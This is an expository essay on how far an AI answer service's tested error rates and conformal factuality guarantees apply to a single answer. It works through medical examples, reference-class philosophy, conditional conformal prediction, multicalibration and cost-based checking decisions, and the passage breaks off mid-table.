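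Thorn considers a similar case, a dachshund, which is both a small-breed dog and a boarhound. If 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and there are no data on dachshunds, it seems reasonable to put the dachshund's chance between 40% and 60%. The porphyria user could likewise put the chance of error between 8% and 40%. That range is informative, but it is not a proven limit, because the overlap between the two groups makes up so little of either that its own error rate could be anything from 0% to 100% without changing the 8% or the 40%.

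In Devanesan's example, a doctor may know the effect of each of two drugs and still not know what they do together, because the effects may add up, cancel out or turn harmful. Something similar could be true of the porphyria answer. If the guideline is for general pain relief and doesn't mention porphyria, the citation may raise the risk of error, since the model could be applying ordinary advice to a patient for whom it is dangerous. If specialists wrote the guideline for porphyria, the risk may be well under 8%.

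Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how the two features combine. The simplest is that among right answers, and separately among wrong ones, citing a guideline is equally common for rare and common diseases. The overall odds of error can then be multiplied by one factor for each feature. Over all visible answers, the odds of wrong to right are 100 to 500, or 0.2. For rare diseases they are 8 to 12, about 3.3 times as high, and for answers that cite guidelines they are 8 to 92, about 0.43 times as high. The product, 0.2 × 3.3 × 0.43, is about 0.29, which corresponds to a chance of error of about 22%. Three checked answers are too few to test the assumption, and Devanesan holds that a person without evidence about the interaction has no rational credence to adopt. That seems too strict for someone who has to act on the pain tonight, but 22% deserves far less trust than 16.7%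 did for the first user.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that the problem becomes easier for anyone who makes many predictions. If two methods assign different probabilities to many cases, those cases form their own group, and its outcomes will be evidence against at least one of the methods. The operator, unlike the user, could check another 200 guideline-citing answers about rare diseases and learn whether the error rate is close to 8%, 40% or neither. Roth and Tolbert accept that this does not solve the problem for a single individual. The porphyria user can instead open the guideline and see whether it covers the disease, which is quicker.

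### When the case itself gives the game away

Details of a particular case can show that a group's error rate doesn't apply to it, even if the rate is exactly right for the group. Ronald Fisher, Neyman's contemporary and opponent, held that if the data reveal a subset of cases in which a procedure succeeds unusually often or rarely, that subset matters to the inference. Statisticians call these recognisable or relevant subsets. Morey and colleagues illustrate them with a story about a lost submarine, adapted from older statistical writing.

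Rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch of a lost submarine. The submarine is 10 metres long, and the hatch is exactly halfway along it. Two bubbles rise to the surface, each from a random point along the hull, so the hatch is at most 5 metres from either. A statistician proposes using the stretch between the bubbles as an interval for the hatch's position. Each bubble is equally likely to come from the front half or the back half, so the bubbles fall on opposite sides of the hatch half the time, which makes this a valid 50% confidence procedure.

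If the bubbles are 9 metres apart, they must have come from different halves of the hull, because each half is only 5 metres long, so the interval between them is certain to contain the hatch. If they are half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere along a stretch of 9.5 metres, and the interval covers only half a metre of it, so the chance that it contains the hatch is 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. For bubbles d metres apart, the chance is d/(10 − d) if d is 5 or less, and 100% if d is more than 5. Bubbles land more than 5 metres apart a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of cases, the interval contains the hatch one time in three on average, which makes the overall success rate exactly 50%.

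Morey and colleagues compare this with other 50% procedures. One covers the 1.46 metres on either side of the midpoint between the bubbles, and another covers the middle half of the positions still possible for the hatch. The table gives each procedure's success rate once the rescuers know the distance between the bubbles. The rows for 2 and 4 metres follow from the same geometry.

| Distance between the bubbles | From bubble to bubble | Midpoint ± 1.46 m | Middle half of possible positions |
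|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 m | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| 4 m | 67% | 49% | 50% |
| 9 m | 100% | 100% | 50% |

All three procedures have the same guarantee, but a rescuer who has seen the bubbles would be right to quote 50% only for the one in the last column. Morey and colleagues know of two general ways to avoid the contradiction. One, Neyman's, is to assign no probability to a particular interval. The other is to calculate the probability from the observed data every time, as Bayesian statisticians do and as was done for the last column.

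In the comments under Gelman's 2014 post *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals*, Morey argued that a procedure can have the promised success rate and still be no guide to the case at hand. A reader had complained that the example was a straw man because no sane person would use two bubbles this way. Morey answered that the set-up came from a statistician's 1939 paper and that its absurdity was deliberate. The reader was right that a bizarre procedure is weak evidence about ordinary ones. However, the textbook interval for an average also has recognisable subsets with different success rates. Robert Buehler and others found, from 1959 onwards, that wide intervals contain the true value more often than narrow ones. The subsets are even plainer in a factuality filter, because anyone can see whether an output is empty, and the error rate is 0% for empty outputs and 16.7%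 for the rest.

The submarine and filter examples support the same rule. A group's error rate applies to a member unless the user has relevant information about that case, and information is relevant if cases that share it have a different error rate. The evidence for a different rate may be a count, like the one for rare diseases, or an understanding of how errors arise, as when a drug is newer than the reference book the reviewers used. Knowing that the answer came on a Tuesday is irrelevant. A feeling that the answer sounds wrong matters only if such feelings have gone along with errors in the past. Users also can't dismiss the rate because their question is unusual, since every question is unusual in some respect.

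People sometimes apply a group's rate to a person even when they can plainly see information that makes it the wrong rate to use. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident from the memoirs of the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, and she apparently inferred from this that he was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so the relevant group was people without uniforms, hardly any of whom could have been staff.

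### Whose probability is it?

Doctors quote risks for individual patients, and philosophers of medicine disagree about what those numbers describe. Fuller starts with a decision aid for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In one low-risk population, 3 in 100 people will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug, and 2 in 100 with it. Advocates of evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on clinical studies, take this to mean that the drug lowers the patient's own risk from 3% to 2%. On Fuller's reading, they are treating risk as a propensity, a physical tendency inside the patient, like the tendency of a loaded die to land on six.

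Fuller doubts that the studies can establish 3% as each patient's propensity to have a heart attack. Biology may fix in advance who has one, in which case each patient's propensity is 0% or 100%. Even if heart attacks do involve chance, propensities probably vary a great deal, since the observed risk of heart attack or stroke runs from under 1% to over 50% across common subgroups. The studies also count outcomes in a population, which is like knowing the mix of coloured balls in an urn without examining the one in your hand. Fuller therefore proposes reading the 3% as a credence, the degree of belief a doctor ought to have if the study is the only evidence. A doctor with independent evidence about the patient can start from 3% and adjust.

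Devanesan replies that calling the final number a credence does not help the doctor reach it. A patient from the 3% population may also smoke, have diabetes and run marathons, and each of these facts places the patient in another group with another rate. Fuller leaves room for clinical judgement here, but Devanesan objects that judgement without constraints could allow almost any figure. Devanesan thinks credences should track propensities, and that the hard part is estimating those propensities, preferably from a model of what causes the outcome.

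Devanesan's argument about the choice of group is stronger, because nothing in Fuller's proposal would help the porphyria user decide between 8% and 40%. But Fuller's account of what the number means fits an AI answer even better than it fits a heart attack. A future heart attack may depend on chance, whereas the answer about the painkiller already exists and is either right or wrong, since the two drugs either interact or don't. An operator could measure the model's tendency to err by asking it the same question a hundred times and counting the errors, but the 16.7% can only express the user's uncertainty about the one answer they have. A causal model of the kind Devanesan prefers would require knowing why the AI makes false claims about drug combinations, and an operator who knew that would presumably correct the cause first.

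In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) tries to replace both readings. He proposes that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. For example, the actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They had presumably reduced her case to that of a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Höltgen thinks she was right to treat the figure as her own risk, provided that everyone understands that it depends on the category and the table of rates, and that another method could have produced a different number.

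Höltgen judges such methods by their calibration, meaning that the predicted chances over a given set of cases should add up to the number of events. Suppose one method gives each of the medical service's 1,000 test outputs a 10% chance of error, while another gives 0% to the 400 empty outputs and 16.7% to the 600 visible ones. Both correctly predict a total of 100 errors. Over the visible answers alone, the first method predicts 60 errors when there were 100, so only the second is calibrated. Neither 10% nor 16.7% is the true chance for the painkiller answer, but a person who will act only on visible answers should prefer the method calibrated on them. Höltgen concludes that the reference-class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose the method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

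This resolves the metaphysical version of the problem much as Hájek did. The epistemological version remains, because the operator has checked only three answers of the kind the porphyria user cares about. Höltgen concedes that calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for in rare, high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. A good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust the prediction, though more caution than usual may be sensible. In 1878 the philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that reasoning from probabilities over a limited number of trials was logical only for people who cared about the whole community's fate as well as their own, a condition patients may find hard to meet.

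### Believing an answer or only betting on it

Suppose the service improved until only one visible answer in 1,000 contained a false claim, and nothing specific to the painkiller answer gave the user reason to estimate a different chance of error. The user could then put the chance that the answer is right at 99.9%, but it still isn't obvious that the user may simply believe it.

Kyburg described the difficulty in 1961 in what is now called the lottery paradox. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, and if that is enough for belief, a reasonable person believes it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If the person combines these beliefs, they believe that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will. A hospital could face the same problem if an audit found one error among 1,000 of the improved service's answers but did not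 record which answer was wrong. If the hospital accepted all 1,000 as true and copied them into its handbook, it would believe every entry while knowing that one was wrong.

Kyburg's solution was to deny that a person who reasonably believes each of many things may always believe them all together. This keeps the idea that a high enough probability justifies belief, but gives up a familiar form of reasoning. Other philosophers keep the reasoning and conclude that high probability alone is not enough. They can point out that, before the draw, most people would think it wrong to tell a friend flatly "your ticket will lose", even though it almost certainly will. Yet the same people will say that two drugs are safe together after reading it in a leaflet, although leaflets sometimes contain misprints.

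Courts face a version of the same puzzle. Roth and Tolbert discuss a later variant of a case the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented in 1977. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Alfred was there, so the chance that he sneaked in is 99%. Few people would make Alfred pay damages on that basis, though many would accept the testimony of a witness who is right less than 99% of the time.

The variant suggests that the 99% was perhaps never a secure basis for a verdict because it was only one of several rates that applied to Alfred. He is also a former boy scout and a Canadian. Nine of the 10 scouts at the rodeo paid, which puts the chance that he sneaked in at 10%, and 2 of the 3 Canadians paid, which puts it at about 33%. This explanation is incomplete, because the reluctance to assert remains in the lottery, where there are no competing groups. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher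 developed another explanation in 2012, which is that the attendance figures would have been the same if Alfred had bought a ticket, whereas a witness who saw him climb the fence would probably not have reported it if he had walked through the gate.

An error rate has the same weakness as the attendance figures, because the service's test results would be the same even if the painkiller answer were false. The filter's score for each claim is somewhat better, because it depends on whether the model repeats the claim when it answers again, and a false claim is less likely to recur. But models can repeat the same mistake. The painkiller's entry in a drug reference book is better still, since the editors would probably have printed a warning if the combination were dangerous.

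Philosophers who think that belief is just high confidence don't accept that any of this bars the user from believing. People believe on statistical grounds that their flight will land safely, and on this view the awkwardness about lottery tickets concerns what is polite or useful to assert. The dispute is unresolved, but it makes little difference to the user of the actual service. With a 16.7% error rate, the answer has about an 83% chance of being free of false claims, and few defenders of this view would consider that high enough for believing a claim about drug safety. Betting doesn't require a minimum level of confidence, so it is reasonable to bet at suitable odds that Alfred didn't pay. Similarly, a person can ring the pharmacist because one in six visible answers contains a false claim, without believing that this one does.

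## How far a guarantee can be narrowed towards one answer

Only 20 of the medical service's visible answers concerned rare diseases, so the user with porphyria had little evidence to use. Suppose the operator now groups uncommon conditions with rare ones. The wider group has 100 visible answers, including the original 20, and the remaining 500 visible answers concern common conditions.

| Visible answers | Number | Wrong | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
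|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 500 | 60 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
| Rare conditions | 100 | 40 | 40% | 30% to 50% |
| All | 600 | 100 | 16.7% | 14% to 20% |

The painkiller user takes a tablet for high blood pressure, a common condition, so 12% is a better estimate for that answer than 16.7%. For a question about a rare condition, 40% is the better starting estimate. Both figures come from test results, and the operator has not proved a guarantee for either group.

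The operator could try to prove a limit for each group, then divide the groups further by drug, age or answer length. Dividing far enough would lead to a guarantee for the painkiller question alone.

### Why no method can cover every single question

Such a guarantee would have the form

P(output correct | question = x) ≥ 1 − a, for every possible source of data and almost every x,

where a is again the tolerated error rate and "almost every" excuses a set of questions with probability zero. Because the question is fixed, its difficulty no longer averages out against other people's easier questions. If the answer's claims are already settled as true or false, the only chance left is in the draw of the calibration set.

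Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that this guarantee is useless in practice, adapting an earlier result by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. The theorem assumes only that the operator has a finite number of cases drawn independently from one source, and it covers questions that have zero probability of recurring in exactly the same form. When predicting a number, the method must return an infinitely long range with probability at least 1 − a. When choosing a label, it must include each label, however absurd, in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − a. With four labels and a 10% error limit, the average set therefore has at least 3.6 labels. A method that ignores the question could do as well by listing all four labels 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

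The proof compares two worlds that almost always produce the same calibration data. For a factuality filter, the argument is roughly this. Suppose one exact question, together with its answer, makes up a millionth of the service's traffic, and the answer contains the true claim that two drugs are safe together. The second world is identical except that this claim is false. A random calibration set of 1,000 cases includes the question at most 0.1% of the time. In all other draws, the data are the same in both worlds, so the filter treats the claim the same way. Since the guarantee allows the filter to keep the false claim at most 10% of the time in the second world, the filter can keep the true claim at most 10.1% of the time in the first.

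The same reasoning applies to every claim in every answer to an equally rare question, so the filter would have to delete each such claim about nine times out of ten. This holds even when the model is highly confident, because without assumptions this could be the one question on which its confidence is misplaced. The strict theorem does not cover written questions, since they can recur word for word, but the example shows that recurrence hardly helps when a question is rare.

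Every way of narrowing the guarantee to one answer requires giving up one of the conditions. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, mentions knowing the true source of the data, assuming one as Bayesian statisticians do, or having a question that recurs. If one user in fifty asked the painkiller question and got the same answer, the operator could calibrate on those cases alone, but having a pharmacist check the answer once would be easier.

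Another option is to assume that similar questions have similar error rates. The guarantee can then be met in the limit, as the number of calibration cases grows. The assumption is reasonable for blood pressure at ages 50 and 51, but riskier for questions about drugs, where changing one name can turn a safe combination into a dangerous one. Settling for the median outcome among people like a given patient doesn't help much either. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions, locating that median is as hard as predicting the patient's own outcome.

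In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a weaker requirement, a guarantee that holds in every possible group above a minimum size, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to get this is to lower the error limit over all outputs until even a group that contained every error would meet its own limit. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do essentially better.

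The crude way requires a much stricter filter. To hold every group that makes up a tenth of the questions to a 10% error limit, the medical service would have to run its filter at 1%. For every group that makes up a hundredth, it would need 0.1%. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 0.1% limit puts the cut-off at the highest score that any false claim reached in the calibration set.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

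Much of that drawback comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every possible group, including collections of people with nothing in common. As Barber and colleagues point out, a patient mostly wants to know how well the method works for similar patients. The operator can therefore choose the groups that matter and apply the guarantee only to those, usually by setting a separate cut-off for each.

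Like an overall guarantee, a group guarantee can mislead if withheld answers count as correct. Suppose that 100 of the medical service's 400 withheld answers concerned common conditions and 300 concerned rare ones. The error rate over all outputs is then 60 in 600 for common conditions and 40 in 400 for rare ones, or 10% in both groups. The operator could advertise "at most 10% wrong, for common and rare conditions alike", even though 40 of the 100 visible answers about rare conditions contained a false claim. A user reading an answer needs a group guarantee that covers only visible answers.

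Narrow groups also contain few cases. The table shows how precisely a test can measure an error rate when a fifth of the answers it checks are wrong.

| Errors found | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 18% to 23% |

With only ten labelled answers, the true error rate could be better than the service's average or several times worse. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. If a condition accounts for 1% of questions, the operator must label around 10,000 randomly chosen questions to find 100 about it. The operator can label fewer questions by seeking out ones about that condition, because a separate cut-off requires a fair sample only from its own group.

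At a 10% error limit, the group guarantee holds with as few as nine calibration cases. But by the Beta formula, about 13% of calibration sets that small produce a filter that is wrong more than 20% of the time.

Separate cut-offs also require that groups don't overlap, which is awkward for an answer that concerns a rare disease and also cites a guideline. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed this restriction. They start by giving every question x a weight f(x) and comparing the success rate with the target under that weighting:

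E[ f(X) × (C − (1 − a)) ] = 0,

where C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't, and E means the average over new questions and calibration sets. If the equation held for every possible f, the success rate would be 1 − a for every single question, which the theorem rules out for any useful method. Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a class of functions that the operator chooses. A class containing only constants gives the ordinary marginal guarantee. A function that is 1 for questions about rare conditions and 0 for the rest adds a guarantee for that group. The larger the class, the closer the guarantee comes to single questions.

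To meet these requirements, the method replaces the single cut-off with a curve that can take a different value for each question. It fits the curve to the calibration scores by quantile regression, which penalises a score above the curve by 1 − a times its distance from the curve and a score below by a times its distance. With a 10% error limit, a score above the curve is penalised nine times as much as one equally far below, so the best curve leaves about one score in ten above it in each named group. The fit also includes the new question. Its score is unknown, so the method considers the possible values and uses as its cut-off the largest one that doesn't exceed the curve fitted with it.

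The operator could now hold answers about rare diseases and answers that cite guidelines to the same limit, so their error rates would no longer conflict. Answers in both groups could still be wrong far more often, unless the operator also defined those answers as a group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this kind of relaxation as only a partial way around the impossibility result.

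A finer guarantee also needs more data. For k groups, n calibration cases and a group that makes up a share p of the questions, Gibbs and colleagues prove that the success rate in that group lies between

1 − a and 1 − a + k / ((n + 1)p).

The lower limit on the success rate protects the user, and the upper limit restricts how far the method can overshoot its target. With a target of 90%, 20 groups and 10,000 cases, a group with 5% of the questions has a success rate of at most 94%. With 1,000 cases the upper limit is above 100%, so it doesn't prevent the filter from deleting far more than it needs to. A version of the method that adds a little randomness to the cut-off has a success rate that exactly matches the target, on average over calibration sets.

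### Changing the percentage instead of the text

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied this framework to language models in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by their page views in January 2023. They counted a biography as correct if at most three false claims remained after filtering, because a stricter standard left too little text. With a single cut-off, the success rate was lower for people with less popular pages, about whom the model had probably seen little. Cut-offs that took page views into account evened out the success rates by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

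*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* reports results from the same kind of test without the allowance for three false claims. At an 80% target, the single cut-off succeeded for 74% of the least-viewed subjects and 85% of the most-viewed.

A strict filter still deletes text after the success rates are evened out. In one example from Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" in four sentences about the recommended age, the two doses and the advice to consult a healthcare provider. The standard filter, fixed at a 90% level, deleted almost all of the answer, while their method kept nearly all of it at 63%. A small part of that difference comes from the better scoring method that the 63% version also used.

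They measured the effect of better scoring separately, using a set of medical questions. Their training procedure combined four existing confidence scores into one, choosing the combination that let the filter keep the most claims while meeting its targets. At a fixed 10% error limit, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

That still deleted more than half of the text, so the method also lets the percentage vary from answer to answer. It uses part of the data to learn how lenient the filter must be to keep at least 70% of each answer's claims, and the rest of the data to calibrate the filter at those varying levels. In the tests, the resulting percentages ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies. For example, among answers labelled 70% to 75%, about that share contained no unsupported claim. The method can also guarantee this match within named groups,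 such as medical specialties.

The painkiller user learns more from a label of this kind than from "at least 90% of our answers". But the label is still a rate for a group, the answers that received a similar percentage. If the label is 63%, more than a third of those answers contain at least one unsupported claim. A claim counts as unsupported if GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also wrote the answers, found no support for it in a reference answer.

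*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* criticises varying percentages as unsuitable for medicine and other high-stakes uses, which need a fixed error limit. In its comparison, the success rate of Cherian and colleagues' method fell to 72% when it was set to keep about as many claims from the biographies as the paper's own method, which had a 90% success rate. The objection is fair for a hospital that has promised its patients a 10% limit. But openly lowering the percentage doesn't break a promise, and a user with a safe fallback may prefer a nearly complete answer marked 63% to an empty one covered by a 90% guarantee.

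### Cut-offs that adapt to the question

A user may not fit neatly into any of the operator's categories. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the wording of the question instead of categories. The method turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small neural network learns to predict from the embedding how strict the cut-off must be. The method divides the claims' scores by this prediction and calibrates a single cut-off for the rescaled scores on separate data.

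The test used 300 texts in each of eight categories, with a target of 80%. The table shows results on four of these categories for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

| Category | Success rate, single cut-off | Success rate, adaptive | Claims removed, single cut-off | Claims removed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
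| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

Across all eight categories, the average distance from the target fell from 6.45 to 0.85 percentage points. For Mistral 7B, another small model, it fell from 3.60 to 0.87. The filter deleted about as much as before, but it deleted more from the categories where the model made more mistakes. Either way, it removed about four fifths of the correct claims.

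The proof behind this method covers only the average over all questions. The improvement within categories was observed in tests and depends on how well the network predicts. Results also varied more between random splits of the data than with a single cut-off. Where the operator does know the category, separate cut-offs came closer still, with an average distance of 0.33 points for Mistral and 0.50 for Gemma.

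*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* sets a separate cut-off for each named group and aims to delete fewer claims. It combines three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true. It then ranks the claims from most to least probable and keeps them in that order for as long as the product of their probabilities does not drop below the cut-off. For instance, claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 give running products of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83, so a cut-off of 0.90 keeps the first three. The product is a rough estimate of the chance that all the kept claims are true, which is what the guarantee is about.

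On medical questions with a 90% target, this method kept 50% of the claims, compared with 31% for Cherian and colleagues' method at a fixed level and 2% for the standard filter. Success rates were between 89% and 91% in every group tested, whether defined by kind of medical question or by level of risk. The percentages are hard to compare across papers, since Cherian and colleagues' own fixed-level figures were 24% and 39%. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

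The group guarantees depend on the mix of questions within each group. When the researchers calibrated on easy medical questions and tested on hard ones, success rates at the 90% target fell to between 82% and 88%. Resampling the calibration cases to better match the test questions raised the success rates to between 89% and 94%.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* applies Gibbs and colleagues' framework to lists of candidate answers, at least one of which should be correct. On trivia questions with a 70% target, lists made with a single cut-off contained a correct answer only 49% of the time in the worse of two groups. The two main versions of the new method raised this to 63% and 69%. On school mathematics problems, the success rate in the hardest of five groups rose from about 80% to between 88% and 89%, still well below the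 95% target.

In the same experiments, a learned cut-off without the formal correction reached 69% on the trivia questions and 88% on the mathematics problems, about as good as the best corrected version. Most of the practical benefit in these tests therefore came from recognising hard questions. The formal correction mattered more on artificial data, where it raised the worst group from 84% to 89%, against a target of 90%.

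### When two models disagree about the same answers

All the filters described so far try to control errors by changing what the user sees. An operator can instead leave the answer unchanged and attach an estimate of its chance of being wrong. The estimate should be right on average in every group that anyone has reason to check, a property called multicalibration. Under Roth and Tolbert's definition, a model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its average prediction in each group is within a small tolerance ε of the observed frequency.

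Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three other computer scientists introduced the idea in 2018, along with a procedure for achieving it. The procedure looks for a group whose predictions are off, shifts them to match the observed frequency, and repeats. Suppose a model gives every visible answer from the medical service a 16.7% chance of error. That is too high for common conditions and too low for rare ones, so the procedure changes the predictions to 12% for common conditions and 40% for rare ones. The average squared difference between prediction and outcome falls from 0.139 to 0.128. Each correction reduces this error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't go below zero, so the procedure must stop. The groups may overlap. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the rarest group gets rarer.

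Two models can pass all these checks and still disagree about individuals. For answers about rare diseases that cite a guideline, one model might put the chance of error at 8% and another at 40%. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein showed in 2023 how to resolve such disagreements by using them to find errors in the models. Their procedure collects the cases where the predictions differ by more than ε and splits them by which model's prediction is higher. In the larger of these two sets, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be more than ε/2 away from the observed frequency. The procedure then corrects that model's predictions in that set.

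If the operator checked 200 of the disputed answers, one model would predict 16 errors and the other 80. Finding 50 would be evidence against both predictions, and the procedure would move both estimates of the error rate towards 25%. Each correction makes a model more accurate overall, and the process ends when the two models agree closely on nearly all cases.

Roth and Tolbert consider two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1. They estimate that the procedure needs on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled examples to bring the models' predictions within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. The same formula gives about 3,000 examples for agreement within 10 points on 90% of cases. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate scale only. Even 3,000 examples is three times the size of the medical service's calibration set, but it is realistic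 for a large company. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of detail the models use about each case.

For Roth and Tolbert, scale reduces the reference-class problem in the sense that an organisation making many predictions never has to choose arbitrarily between two equally well-supported models that disagree about a large share of cases. But the user with porphyria may be one of the few people on whom the reconciled models still disagree. Even when the models agree, both may leave out something about that user's case, because agreement shows only that they no longer contradict each other on a large scale.

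### Whether the same score means the same for everyone

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu argues that calibration within racial groups doesn't ensure that a given score "means the same thing" for a Black person and a white person. Many writers on fairness claim that it does, for example when the scores predict whether someone will commit a crime. Hu's reason is that each person also has an age, a sex and many other features, and calibration for one grouping doesn't reveal which group's frequency applies to the person.

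In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. Overall, 80% of people with this score have the predicted outcome. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has this score.

| How Emily is classified | Frequency of the outcome among people like her with a score of 8 |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, aged 20 and female | 70% |

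The scores are calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Among men with a score of 8, the frequency is 92.5%. A judge who knew only that the scores were calibrated by race would take Emily's 8 to mean an 80% chance, although her chance is 70% based on more specific figures.

Adding more groups doesn't fully answer the objection. Hu observes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group made up of its mistakes. Defenders of the "same meaning" view also face a dilemma, since anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's frequency directly and wouldn't need calibration, while anyone who didn't know it couldn't tell whether calibration had secured the same meaning. Hu grants that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, and leaves open whether calibration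 matters to fairness for some other reason.

The argument about perfect predictors proves less than it seems to, because nobody can recognise the group of an algorithm's mistakes before the outcomes are known. A judge or a patient therefore couldn't have used membership in that group. That group resembles the artificial group of 100 known wrong answers plus the painkiller answer. Emily's case is stronger because her sex is on the form, but multicalibration is designed to correct this kind of failure. Once someone includes sex among the groups to check, the procedure lowers the women's scores and raises the men's. A relevant feature may still be missing from the list, or too few people may share it for anyone to measure its effect.

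Roth and Tolbert can accept most of this, since they don't claim to have solved the problem for individuals. They ask whether an organisation's models can keep contradicting one another on a large scale, while Hu asks what a particular person's score is evidence of. Hu is right that this last question has no purely statistical answer. But for a patient deciding whether to take a tablet, it is enough that the score is right on average in the groups the patient can recognise and that the patient knows nothing else that would change it, even if the score doesn't mean exactly the same for everyone.

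The painkiller user comes close to meeting those conditions with the 12% figure. The user with porphyria doesn't meet them with the 40% figure, or with any figure calibrated only on rare conditions as a whole, because they also know which disease they have and that the answer cites a guideline.

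## Deciding whether to use, check or discard the answer

The choice depends on the chance of a false claim, which is about 12% for the painkiller answer and 40% for an answer about a rare condition, but also on how much harm an error would do and how much effort a check would take.

### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a check

Suppose a clinic administrator uses the medical service to help draft patient leaflets. The stakes are low because a doctor reads every leaflet before it goes out and would catch any false claim. No patient is at risk, but the administrator would have to spend an hour redrafting if the doctor found an error. Checking the answer in a drug reference book first takes 9 minutes.

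Let p be the chance that the answer contains a false claim, c the cost of a reliable check, and L the loss from an error that the user doesn't detect. Using the answer unchecked costs p × L on average, while checking costs c whether or not the answer is wrong. Checking is therefore cheaper when

p > c / L.

The administrator's threshold is 9/60, or 15%. The table compares it with four error rates from one test of the service.

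| Answers used as the reference class | Error rate | Average loss if used unchecked | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs, as on the label | 10% | 6 minutes | Use |
| Visible answers | 16.7% | 10 minutes | Check |
| Visible answers about common conditions | 12% | 7.2 minutes | Use |
| Visible answers about rare conditions | 40% | 24 minutes | Check |

The decision here depends on the choice of reference class. An administrator who relied on the label would use all 600 visible answers without checking them and lose 6,000 minutes to the 100 errors. Checking all 600 would take 5,400 minutes. The best policy is to check only the 100 answers about rare conditions. This takes 900 minutes and leaves 60 errors in the other answers, which take another 3,600 minutes, for a total of 4,500.

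The test measured these rates imprecisely, so the true rate for all visible answers could be on either side of the threshold. But a wrong choice near the threshold wastes little time. If the true rate were 14%, checking would waste 0.6 minutes per answer, while using answers without checking them when the error rate is 40% would waste 15 minutes each.

If a false claim put the painkiller user in hospital for a day, and only the lost time counted, L would be 1,440 minutes and the threshold about 0.6%. All four rates are far above that, so the user should check the answer whichever group they choose. A student who only wants search terms might lose 15 minutes to a false lead. The threshold would then be 60%, which is above all four rates. The choice of group affects the decision only when some rates are above the threshold and others are below it.

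If no check is available, for example because the pharmacy is closed until morning, the user can either use the answer or discard it and go without the tablet. If putting up with the headache is as bad as losing an hour, discarding the answer is better than using it whenever the chance of error exceeds 60/1,440, or about 4%. When all three options are open, the user should choose the one with the lowest expected loss, so discarding the answer makes sense only if going without the tablet is a smaller loss than checking the answer.

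Some people already reason roughly this way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with AI errors, one participant said they were more likely to check an answer if an error would matter more, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. But 11% of participants said they didn't check anything. The study attributes most failures to check to a lack of expertise, which makes checking take more effort.

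### Adding evidence about this particular answer

A user can often do a quick check before deciding whether to do a thorough one. Suppose the administrator has a tool that compares an answer with its cited sources and flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results we would expect from the tool on the 600 visible answers.

| | Common conditions | Rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
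| Wrong answers flagged | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
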